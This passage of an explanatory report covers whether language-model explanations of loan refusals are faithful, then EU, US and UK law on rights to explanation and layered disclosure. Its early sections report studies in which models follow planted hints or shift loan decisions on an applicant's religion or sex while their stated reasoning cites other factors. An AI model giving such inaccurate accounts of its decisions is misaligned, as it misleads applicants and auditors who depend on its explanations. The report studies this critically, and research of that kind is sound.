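| A leaked answer key lists C | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor hint shows where the gap comes from. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion, work through the chemistry and choose C, apparently because of the chemistry. The phrase search counts that as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful if the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. On this hint, the search and panel classified 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet classified as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases.

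The choice of scorer also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 when scored by the search and panel but seventh when scored by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any of the scorers is correct and didn't check them against cases labelled by people. The range of about 40% to 90% therefore depends on one judge's scoring, and a supplier that advertises a "faithfulness rate" for its model should also have to publish how it scored the answers.

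The answer a customer sees may omit influences that appear in the model's chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer, across 10,506 cases in which the model followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. Keyword matching is rough, and because the models had to select one option, many answers may have been too short to mention the hint. Still, a lender that keeps only the final answer could lose the only record of the real influence on a decision.

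### The same loan with one sentence added

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a task much closer to lending than exam questions with planted hints. They had seven models decide 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, compared approval rates, and checked whether the models' reasoning cited that difference as a factor.

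In one pair of loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never cited religion in its reasoning. It based both decisions on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both versions, but treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

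Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, mostly without citing sex as a reason. Three favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English. Another language model altered the applications, and it may sometimes have changed more than it was supposed to. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and the models they tested date from 2025. A lender that plans to check its letters for accuracy could still miss such a bias, because every fact in the reasoning about the debt ratio was correct and a fact-checker would have passed both versions.

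### Is an incomplete account still useful?

Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if, among other things, it covers every factor that was critical to the decision. An explanation that leaves out an influential hint fails that standard. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this wrongly treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A model does many calculations in parallel, and an account a few paragraphs long has to leave most of them out.

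To test this, they had three small models answer each hinted question 128 times. If the hint was missing only because the account was compressed, it should appear in some of the other attempts. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in data tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

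Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% in one. So some of the reasoning did affect the answer, even though it left out the hint. This is a good reason not to call such text worthless. The finding helps an applicant less, because the lender sends one letter, not sixteen, and the factor it omits may be the one that would have justified a complaint.

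In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For GPT-5.4, it changed 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer, but this can also happen when the remaining reasons are enough to support the answer. If an applicant has three missed payments and too much debt, and either would be enough for a refusal, deleting one from the reasoning won't change the decision, even though both reasons could be true.

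The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models fall for hints less often, and they measure instead whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees, bank customers and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

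$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error and scores 30%.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a model explaining itself. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

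These figures are also averages, and depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. An average gain in prediction may be good enough for a developer trying to understand a model, but it gives little protection to an applicant whose letter is misleading.

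### What the lender can tell the applicant

The lender can safely say very little about why it declined the loan if its only evidence is the model's text. It can say that it used a language model and what information the model received, and it can repeat facts from the text that it has checked, for example that repayments take 45% of the applicant's income. It needs other evidence to say that it declined the loan for that reason.

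A lender can test whether a different figure would have changed the decision by rerunning the application. If the model declines it in 19 of 20 runs with the figure at 45%, and approves it in 18 of 20 when the lender changes only that figure to 35%, the lender can say that the lower figure would probably have led to an approval. The lender needs repeated runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outputs, and even a missing comma can change the output.

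A few reruns would not support a statement that religion played no part. An effect of 3.7 percentage points is a net change of about one decision in 27, which the lender could easily miss in a single file. The lender would have to test many pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

The lender could also avoid the problem by letting a scorecard make the decision and using the language model only to turn the scorecard's reasons into a readable letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour this sort of arrangement, but warn that a language model can drop or invent causes when it rewrites an explanation. They recommend tight instructions, a fixed format and a check of the result. A clerk could do that check in a minute for a letter that gives four reasons.

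If the language model does make or draft decisions, the lender should keep enough to reconstruct each one:

- the application and any other documents exactly as the model received them
- the full instructions, including standing ones that the loan officer never sees
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the complete output, with any summary of the reasoning labelled as a summary
- every change a person made to the decision or the letter, with that person's name and reasons

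Human edits to the model's draft are easy to overlook. If the draft mentions the applicant's "unstable family situation" and a loan officer deletes the phrase before posting the letter, the letter looks better but the decision hasn't changed. An auditor would need the original draft to see that there was something to investigate. The lender should run its tests while the supplier still offers that version of the model, because an applicant may complain months later, when nobody can run it any more.

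## Does a legally required explanation let a person challenge a decision?

An applicant who is refused credit may want the lender's reasons so they can get the refusal reversed. Europe's leading case on whether the law gives people enough information to do this was about a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which indicated that she couldn't afford the payments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more than it already had.

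The agency had sent CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK had not received enough information to understand how the agency arrived at her score. The agency gave her no further information, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied. CK challenged the council's decision in court.

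The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, required.

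The GDPR lets a person subject to a fully automated decision express a view on it and contest it. The Court of Justice treated the required information as a means of using these rights, which nobody can do well without understanding the reasons for the decision. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

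The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list was therefore not enough on its own. A company also can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

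The words "actually applied" matter as much as the plain language because they make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference the Vienna court confirmed between the result the company had sent CK and the one behind the refusal. A lender breaks the same rule if it gives a clear reason that played no part in the decision, though the applicant may never find out.

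Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law forbids such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

The judgment favoured CK on the law but did not give her a phone contract. It came more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply the judgment to her case.

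### Which European right covers the loan?

The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing. Companies could once try to avoid it by having the credit agency say that it merely calculates a score and the lender say that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice largely rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski (2026) summarises the ruling in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, producing the score counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right therefore still applies if a loan officer clicks "confirm" on every refusal, but it might not if the officer really weighs each application.

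The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold. If a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and request a review. Górski thinks the required content of the explanation is still vague, since "logic" could mean anything from the categories of data used to a full set of formulas. National courts have sometimes required little detail under the GDPR's similar wording. In a 2023 case that Górski cites, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights that a system gave to factors across all cases, from which the applicant would learn nothing specific about the 14%.

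Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even when a person takes the final decision. Its start date is unclear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended text. But the right covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems that assess creditworthiness. Read literally, the Act already grants the right, but the right may not cover any system for another year.

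Specialists also disagree about whether Article 86 will cover the loan. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the credit directive already provides that right. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats credit scoring as one of the uses Article 86 covers. The phrase "to the extent" also allows a middle position, in which Article 86 applies only where the other laws don't provide the right. For example, a self-employed plumber borrowing for a van is not a consumer under the directive, and if a human made the decision, the GDPR might not provide the right either.

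Lenders won't find a tool certified to satisfy these laws. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act's requirements, but stress that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They gave SHAP full marks for never ignoring an input that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an input with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the output, so that score is generous.

### What American applicants receive

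The American right to specific reasons, which Congress created in the 1970s, applies whether or not a lender uses an algorithm. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, and saying that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

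The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if that item didn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B still stand, so lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons, but they no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would read the rules.

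If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. Federal credit law gives no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays its new statute. The governor signed the statute in May 2026 to replace the state's broader 2024 AI law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. A company must explain an adverse decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days (Nixon Peabody, *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The consumer can have factual errors corrected and ask for a review by a person who has authority to override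 the decision and doesn't simply default to the system's output.

Both rights are limited. The right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so the applicant could correct a wrong card balance but not the 14%. The company has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue.

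Lenders may not have to write a separate refusal notice for Colorado. According to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, the federal refusal notice also satisfies the state's notice requirement for the same decision. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) adds that the notice must include the required information about the automated tool. This exemption covers notices and disclosures, so the rights to correction and review appear to still apply.

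### Changing the next decision or the last one

The explanation "We would have approved you if your card balances had been £2,300 lower" helps an applicant who accepts the refusal and wants to be approved next time, which researchers call *recourse*. An applicant who replies "those balances aren't mine" is saying the decision was wrong and wants it reversed, which is called *contestation*.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both recourse and contestation, because the two need almost opposite information. Useful advice for recourse concerns things the applicant can change, such as debts, while the most powerful evidence for contestation often concerns things they can't change. If the lender would have approved the same application from a person of another race, that is a reason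 to demand a new decision, but it is useless as advice.

The lender also chooses which counterfactual to send. Many can be true at once, because a longer credit history, a smaller loan or a different ethnicity might each have changed the result. In a dispute, the lender has an incentive to mention credit history rather than ethnicity. Choosing the smallest change doesn't solve this, since the lender decides how to measure the size of a change. Huang and Grote think an applicant should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes a forbidden characteristic, whether or not it is the smallest change.

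Checking for every such counterfactual is difficult because characteristics must be tested in combination as well as separately. A model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general, and testing race and sex separately would miss this. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in seven combinations, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

### An error somewhere nearby

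Selbst and Barocas argued that people can challenge a model by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, aim to show that this comparison proves little. They judge a lender by its own aims because, they argue, most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court.

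In their terms, the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold $\tau$, here 90%. The correct decision and the actual one are

$$\text{correct: approve if } p(x)>\tau \qquad\qquad \text{actual: approve if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where $x$ stands for the applicant's true details and $p$ for the true chance of repayment among people with those details. The lender has only an estimate $\hat p$ from its model and the details $\tilde x$ in its files. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *epistemically* incorrect if it differs from the one on the left. They call it *normatively* incorrect if it misjudges what the applicant would really have done.

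In the loan case, if the 14% estimate is accurate, 86 of every hundred refusals at that score are normatively incorrect. None is epistemically incorrect, because the lender knowingly accepted that kind of mistake when it set the cut-off. Most of these applicants would therefore be right to say "I would have paid you back", but this gives the lender no reason to treat any one of them differently.

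Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data and searched the refusals for the one closest to an approval. This applicant had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, so something is clearly wrong with the model. But the explanation doesn't show which decision is the mistake, and it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

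An example adapted from one of theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model doubles the true chance for risky applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20% is estimated at 40% and correctly refused, while another with a true chance of 26% is estimated at 52% and wrongly approved. If the first applicant learns about the second, they can rightly complain that two such similar people should get the same answer, but applying the lender's rule correctly would mean refusing both.

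Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision. If either method's explanation conflicts with common sense, that shows at most that the model errs on some case similar to the applicant's, which is true of almost every model. Common sense can also be wrong. For example, a lender has a good legal reason to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

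The German example shows only what is possible, because the researchers let the tree grow without limit and chose its most striking case. The tree was right about 68% of new applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. But the logical point doesn't depend on the tree performing poorly.

### Three grounds for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision in the applicant's own case. They correspond to possible errors in the file, the model and the choice of what to consider.

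A refusal is easiest to challenge when it rests on wrong data. Suppose the lender's file contains two missed payments that belong to someone with the same name. The lender removes them and reruns the model, and the estimated risk of default falls from 14% to 8%, which is low enough for approval. The lender could then defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result. If the corrected estimate is 12%, which is still too high, the refusal stands even though the applicant has proved an error.

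An explanation is a poor way to find such errors. A letter that mentions missed payments would alert the applicant, but one that mentions only a short credit history would not. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the record and asking whether it is correct. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in CK's case, placing the right to check one's data under the general right of access, not the right to an explanation.

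**Equally good models that disagree.** The lender's model is one of many that the same training process could have produced. Suppose the lender trains 25 versions, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 15 refuse the applicant while 10 approve. If refusal is correct, 10 versions are wrong. If approval is correct, 15 are. Either way, a version picked at random has at least a

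$$\min\left(\tfrac{15}{25},\tfrac{10}{25}\right)=40\%$$

chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to the people they refuse.

The figure shows that the process is unreliable for this applicant, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, and most versions did refuse. It is a better reason to have a person review the file than to approve the loan. Even if all 25 versions refuse and the figure is at its minimum of zero, the refusal could be wrong, because the versions all learned from the same past loans and could share the same error.

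An applicant may challenge a decision with evidence the lender ignored. For example, they may have just signed a permanent contract at twice their old salary, while the model considers only last year's income. The model's estimate may be correct for the facts it has but wrong given the contract. The burden then shifts to the applicant to argue that the new fact matters, because the lender has no model that includes it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such disputes to end in negotiation.

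They back this ground with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the predictions are as good as they can be. This holds with a 50% cut-off but can fail with the lender's 10% cut-off. If 200 applicants each have an 8% risk of default, the lender approves them all and 16 default. If new evidence then splits them into 100 with an 11% risk and 100 with a 5% risk, the lender refuses the first hundred, of whom 89 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 5 default. Mistakes rise from 16 to 94. The lender is still better off, because a 10% cut-off makes sense only if a default costs it about nine times as much as losing a good customer. More evidence therefore helps the lender on average but harms some applicants. A right to *submit* evidence is safer for applicants because they can withhold unhelpful facts.

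The law gives applicants uneven access to these grounds:

| Ground | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Right to see personal data and have it corrected | Right to dispute errors in a credit report; wider correction right in Colorado from 2027 |
| Disagreeing models | No clear right | No clear right |
| Ignored evidence | Right to put one's view to the lender, and to a review under the credit directive | Human review in Colorado from 2027, where commercially reasonable |

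Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously, arguing that it already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence and to try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. For evidence from disagreeing models, they rely partly on a recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, under which companies should minimise the risk of errors. This is weak support for requiring a lender to train 24 extra models. The Court of Justice has so far said only that describing the effect of different data may be enough, which falls well short of letting people test the model themselves.

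### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote share much of this pessimism but defend a role for counterfactuals. They distinguish evidence that justifies reviewing a decision from evidence that justifies overturning it, and require a counterfactual to provide only the first. By that standard, the 38 marks could be quite useful. A loan officer who saw them should want to review the file, even though they don't show that the refusal was wrong.

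An explanation can provide stronger evidence for a challenge when it reveals discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant has a complaint even if the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an explanation can't reveal which decision was mistaken, but this argument has less force in cases of discrimination, and they deliberately leave ethical objections aside.

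Other cases also require background knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests. A counterfactual explanation could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have needed to show that his condition had affected the result but didn't matter for the job.

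They propose letting people choose the questions. The lender would allow a refused applicant to query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier disputes. The applicant could then test whether their postcode affected the decision without waiting for the lender to tell them. The limit is necessary because unrestricted queries could expose other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model.

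Even this would miss some discrimination. If a model has no field for religion, nobody can test how changing a person's religion would affect its decision, though a postcode or name may still act as a proxy for religion. Huang and Grote don't estimate what case workers would cost or say how much cost would be reasonable. They warn that organisations shouldn't treat counterfactuals as a cheap solution without such support.

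### Justifying the decision instead

Górski objects to the whole attempt to give consumers technical explanations, which were designed to help developers improve their models. Górski wants lenders to explain decisions as a judge does when ruling against someone, by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. The judge doesn't describe the firing of neurons or the moment when the answer came to mind. Górski calls a purely technical explanation a "regulatory fiction", meaning that it complies on paper but gives the consumer nothing to act on.

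A justification for declining the loan might state that the lender doesn't lend above a 10% estimated risk, why it chose that limit, which facts in the file put the applicant over it, and why those facts are a fair basis for judging credit. The applicant could then dispute several things that SHAP values leave out, including the limit itself. Requiring a justification would also expose rules that are hard to defend, such as treating someone as a bad risk because they applied at three in the morning.

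The evidence that technical explanations fail consumers is less direct than Górski's conclusion suggests. The user studies that Górski describes in most detail involved lawyers, who found highlighted text and similar outputs alien to their way of working. People refused credit might find an explanation such as "your card balances were too high" clear.

A more serious problem is that a good justification can be false. Górski separates how a decision came about from the reasons that support it, which could let a lender refuse first and find respectable reasons later. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules might catch a wrong income figure, but not a true fact that had no influence on the refusal. The Court of Justice's standard requires the lender to explain what it actually did, which in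 principle rules out reasons found afterwards. A lender could both explain and justify its decision by testing whether the facts it cites changed the estimate and then arguing that they should have.

A judge's reasons also matter because an appeal court can reject them and decide the case again. If only the loan officer who sent the letter reads the applicant's reply, and that officer can't override the score, a well-argued justification won't help the applicant change the decision.

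## What is layered disclosure, and do readers use the layers?

Layered disclosure puts further detail beneath a short summary, so that readers who want only the main points can stop early and those with doubts can keep going. It tries to meet two needs that a single document can rarely meet together. In CK's dispute over her phone contract, for example, the Court of Justice wanted an account of her credit score that an ordinary person could follow, while the expert in Vienna wanted enough detail for CK to check the score.

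### Five layers for the declined loan

A lender could divide what it discloses into five layers, from a one-line notice down to the model itself.

| Layer | What the lender would provide | What is missing compared with the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use an automated system to help us decide on loan applications." | What the system considers and what the lender does with the result |
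| Plain summary | "The system uses your income, debts and credit record to estimate the risk that you won't repay. We decline applications above 10%." | The applicant's own result |
| Explanation of the decision | "Your estimated risk was 14%. The main reasons were your short credit history and high card balances. We would have approved the loan if your balances had been £2,300 lower." | How often the model is wrong, and for whom |
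| Technical documentation | The type of model, the past loans it learned from, its error rates for different groups, the date of the last retraining and the reasons for the 10% cut-off | Any means of checking these statements |
| Restricted access | An auditor or regulator inspects the data and code and runs the model on past applications | No further layer |

In *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook*, a guide for organisations, Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov (2023) call the notice the easiest first step and warn readers not to underestimate it.

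Each step up the table loses information, even if every sentence is true. In the earlier model, the estimated risk falls once card debt passes £8,000. An auditor with access to the model can plot the curve and see the dip. The technical documentation might report only that more card debt generally means more risk. The letter to an applicant who owes £9,000 could truthfully state that paying off £2,300 would have been enough, without warning that paying off only £1,000 would make the estimate worse. The plain summary mentions only "debts", and the notice doesn't mention debt at all.

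The layers also cover different subjects. Bell and colleagues distinguish *local* transparency, which concerns a single decision, from *global* transparency, which concerns how a system works overall. The letter is local, while the notice, the summary and the documentation are global. An applicant who finds the letter unconvincing and opens the technical documentation will learn about error rates and training data but nothing more about their own 14%. Somebody would have to rerun their application on the model to find out more about that figure.

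Tiered access is the part of layered disclosure that determines who may see each layer. The letter goes only to the applicant, while the summary is public. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU law, explains that European data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work. The AI Act adds access to the documentation, data and sometimes source code of high-risk systems. The lender's main choice is whether to publish the technical documentation, which would let outsiders compare it with the summary instead of taking the summary on trust.

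### Britain's two public tiers

The British government introduced a two-layer design, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool they use, and the government publishes the completed template online. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes Tier 1 as high-level information for the public and Tier 2 as comprehensive information about a tool's operation and impact. The template in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021), as updated in 2025, spreads Tier 2 over eight sheets. It lists journalists, civil society groups, academic researchers and other public bodies among the expected readers. Anyone can read both tiers.

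The standard has been mandatory for central government since February 2024, but the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) limits the duty to publish a record to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. This includes a model that scores benefit claimants but not software that schedules staff meetings. Private lenders have no duty to publish anything under the standard, but a government department that used a lender's model to decide on loans would have to publish a record.

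A department decides what to leave out of a record by imagining that somebody has requested the complete version under the Freedom of Information Act. It should publish whatever it would release, and may remove whatever the Act would let it withhold or describe it in more general terms. The UK government generally prefers a more general description to removal, for example giving the type of data a tool uses without naming the datasets. In rare cases, such as a security tool whose existence is secret, the department publishes no record.

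When a department withholds a field completely, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" and the reason. A sample entry explains that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade a defence tool. Marking the field this way is useful because readers can see the gap and question the reason for it. But departments may instead give a vaguer answer without marking it, so readers can't always tell whether an answer is complete.

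Few bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By then, departments, excluding their attached agencies, had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. Departments identified these tools themselves, so they may have overlooked some.

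The British standard rests on government policy, not on a statute. Anyone can read the detailed layer of a record, but Pi and colleagues point out that no regulator approves the records and that departments face no penalties for breaking the rules. They contrast the standard with China's register, Beian, which covers private companies that offer algorithmic services to the public. A company has to submit detailed information for officials to examine, including a security self-assessment for many systems, and may be unable to launch if it fails to comply. The public sees only basic facts, such as the developer and the stated purpose. Pi and colleagues don't judge which register works better, since the two serve different purposes.

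### Separate information for separate readers

Some designs give different groups different information instead of starting everyone with the same summary. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as food couriers, sets separate duties to inform workers, their representatives and the authorities.

In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026), the campaign group Privacy International asks companies to publish a register, in non-technical language, of every algorithm that affects how they manage their workers. Each entry would start with two or three sentences on the algorithm's purpose, then show how much each input matters, with anything from a rating of high, medium or low to exact weights. The group also wants collective agreements to give workers access to meaningful information about the algorithms, confidentially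 if necessary.

Representatives can compare many people's cases, which another layer of text doesn't let a single reader do. A union can collect hundreds of pay slips and notice that drivers who refuse late jobs get fewer offers the next day. Refused loan applicants usually have no union or similar body. A consumer organisation could do this work for them, but only if enough applicants sent it their refusal letters.

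The three layers in *A three-layered transparency framework for communicating algorithmic systems in the public sector* (Correa, Luco and colleagues, 2026) are the information people receive, their relationship with the organisation, and the institutions around the system, rather than levels of detail. For the loan, these might correspond to the reasons in the letter, whether a person at the lender will discuss them, and whether a regulator supervises lenders properly. A lender could write excellent notices at every level of detail and still neglect the last two layers.

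The framework draws on six focus groups with 48 people in Chile, who discussed algorithms that affect access to education and health benefits. Participants tended to assume that AI was reliable when they discussed it in the abstract. When they discussed specific systems with serious consequences, they wanted explanations of how the institution worked and wanted people to stay in control. They wanted different information before and after a decision, and favoured progressive disclosure, in which details appear step by step. This is good evidence of what people ask for, but it can't show whether they would open the further details at home.

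Investors are another audience. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the reasoning behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope consults for it. They argue that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions, and that one report can't serve them all. An investor in the lender would want to know how much of its business depends on the model and which executive is responsible for the model. The applicant's letter includes neither.

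They recommend that companies focus on *material* information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. They also recommend reporting on a regular schedule, using the same methods each year. What counts as material depends on who the main readers are. A fault that leads the lender to refuse 300 creditworthy people might make no difference to an investor, though it matters a great deal to those 300. If each audience gets its own report, someone also has to make sure the reports agree.

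### Do people open the next layer?

The best-known experiment on layered notices is about website privacy policies, not algorithms. By 2005 several large companies had put a one-screen summary with standard headings in front of their full policy, and European regulators supported the idea. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, published by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues in 2009, tested it with 749 internet users. Each participant saw one policy under the invented company name "Acme" and answered multiple-choice questions with three possible answers. Participants could look for the answers in the policy, so the experiment tested whether they could find and understand information, not whether they could remember it.

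Three companies' policies appeared in both a full and a layered version. The table shows the share of people who answered correctly with the full policy, followed by the share with the layered version.

| Question | Microsoft | IBM | O'Reilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the website use cookies? | 96% / 86% | 86% / 69% | 100% / 80% |
| Is there a link to a form for leaving the email marketing list? | 33% / 18% | 29% / 19% | 93% / 92% |
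| May the company share your email address for marketing? | 49% / 52% | 67% / 56% | 50% / 62% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 41% / 16% | 42% / 33% | 26% / 34% |

Readers of layered policies took an average of 5.7 minutes over the telemarketing question, compared with 8.2 minutes for readers of ordinary full policies. But only 28% of the layered-policy readers got it right, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. The summaries generally didn't cover telemarketing, so people had to open the full policy to find the answer. McDonald and colleagues concluded that most hadn't opened it. They inferred this from the wrong answers and reported no record of clicks, but in earlier tests of another format they had also found that people rarely expanded it to see more detail.

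Layering could work well when the short layer contained the answer. O'Reilly's short layer included text about leaving the email list, and 92% of its readers answered that question correctly, in an average of 2.2 minutes. Readers of O'Reilly's full policy did about as well (93%) but took 3.4 minutes. O'Reilly had no layered policy, so the researchers wrote one, following an industry guide. How well a layered notice works seems to depend on how well its author guesses what people will want to know.

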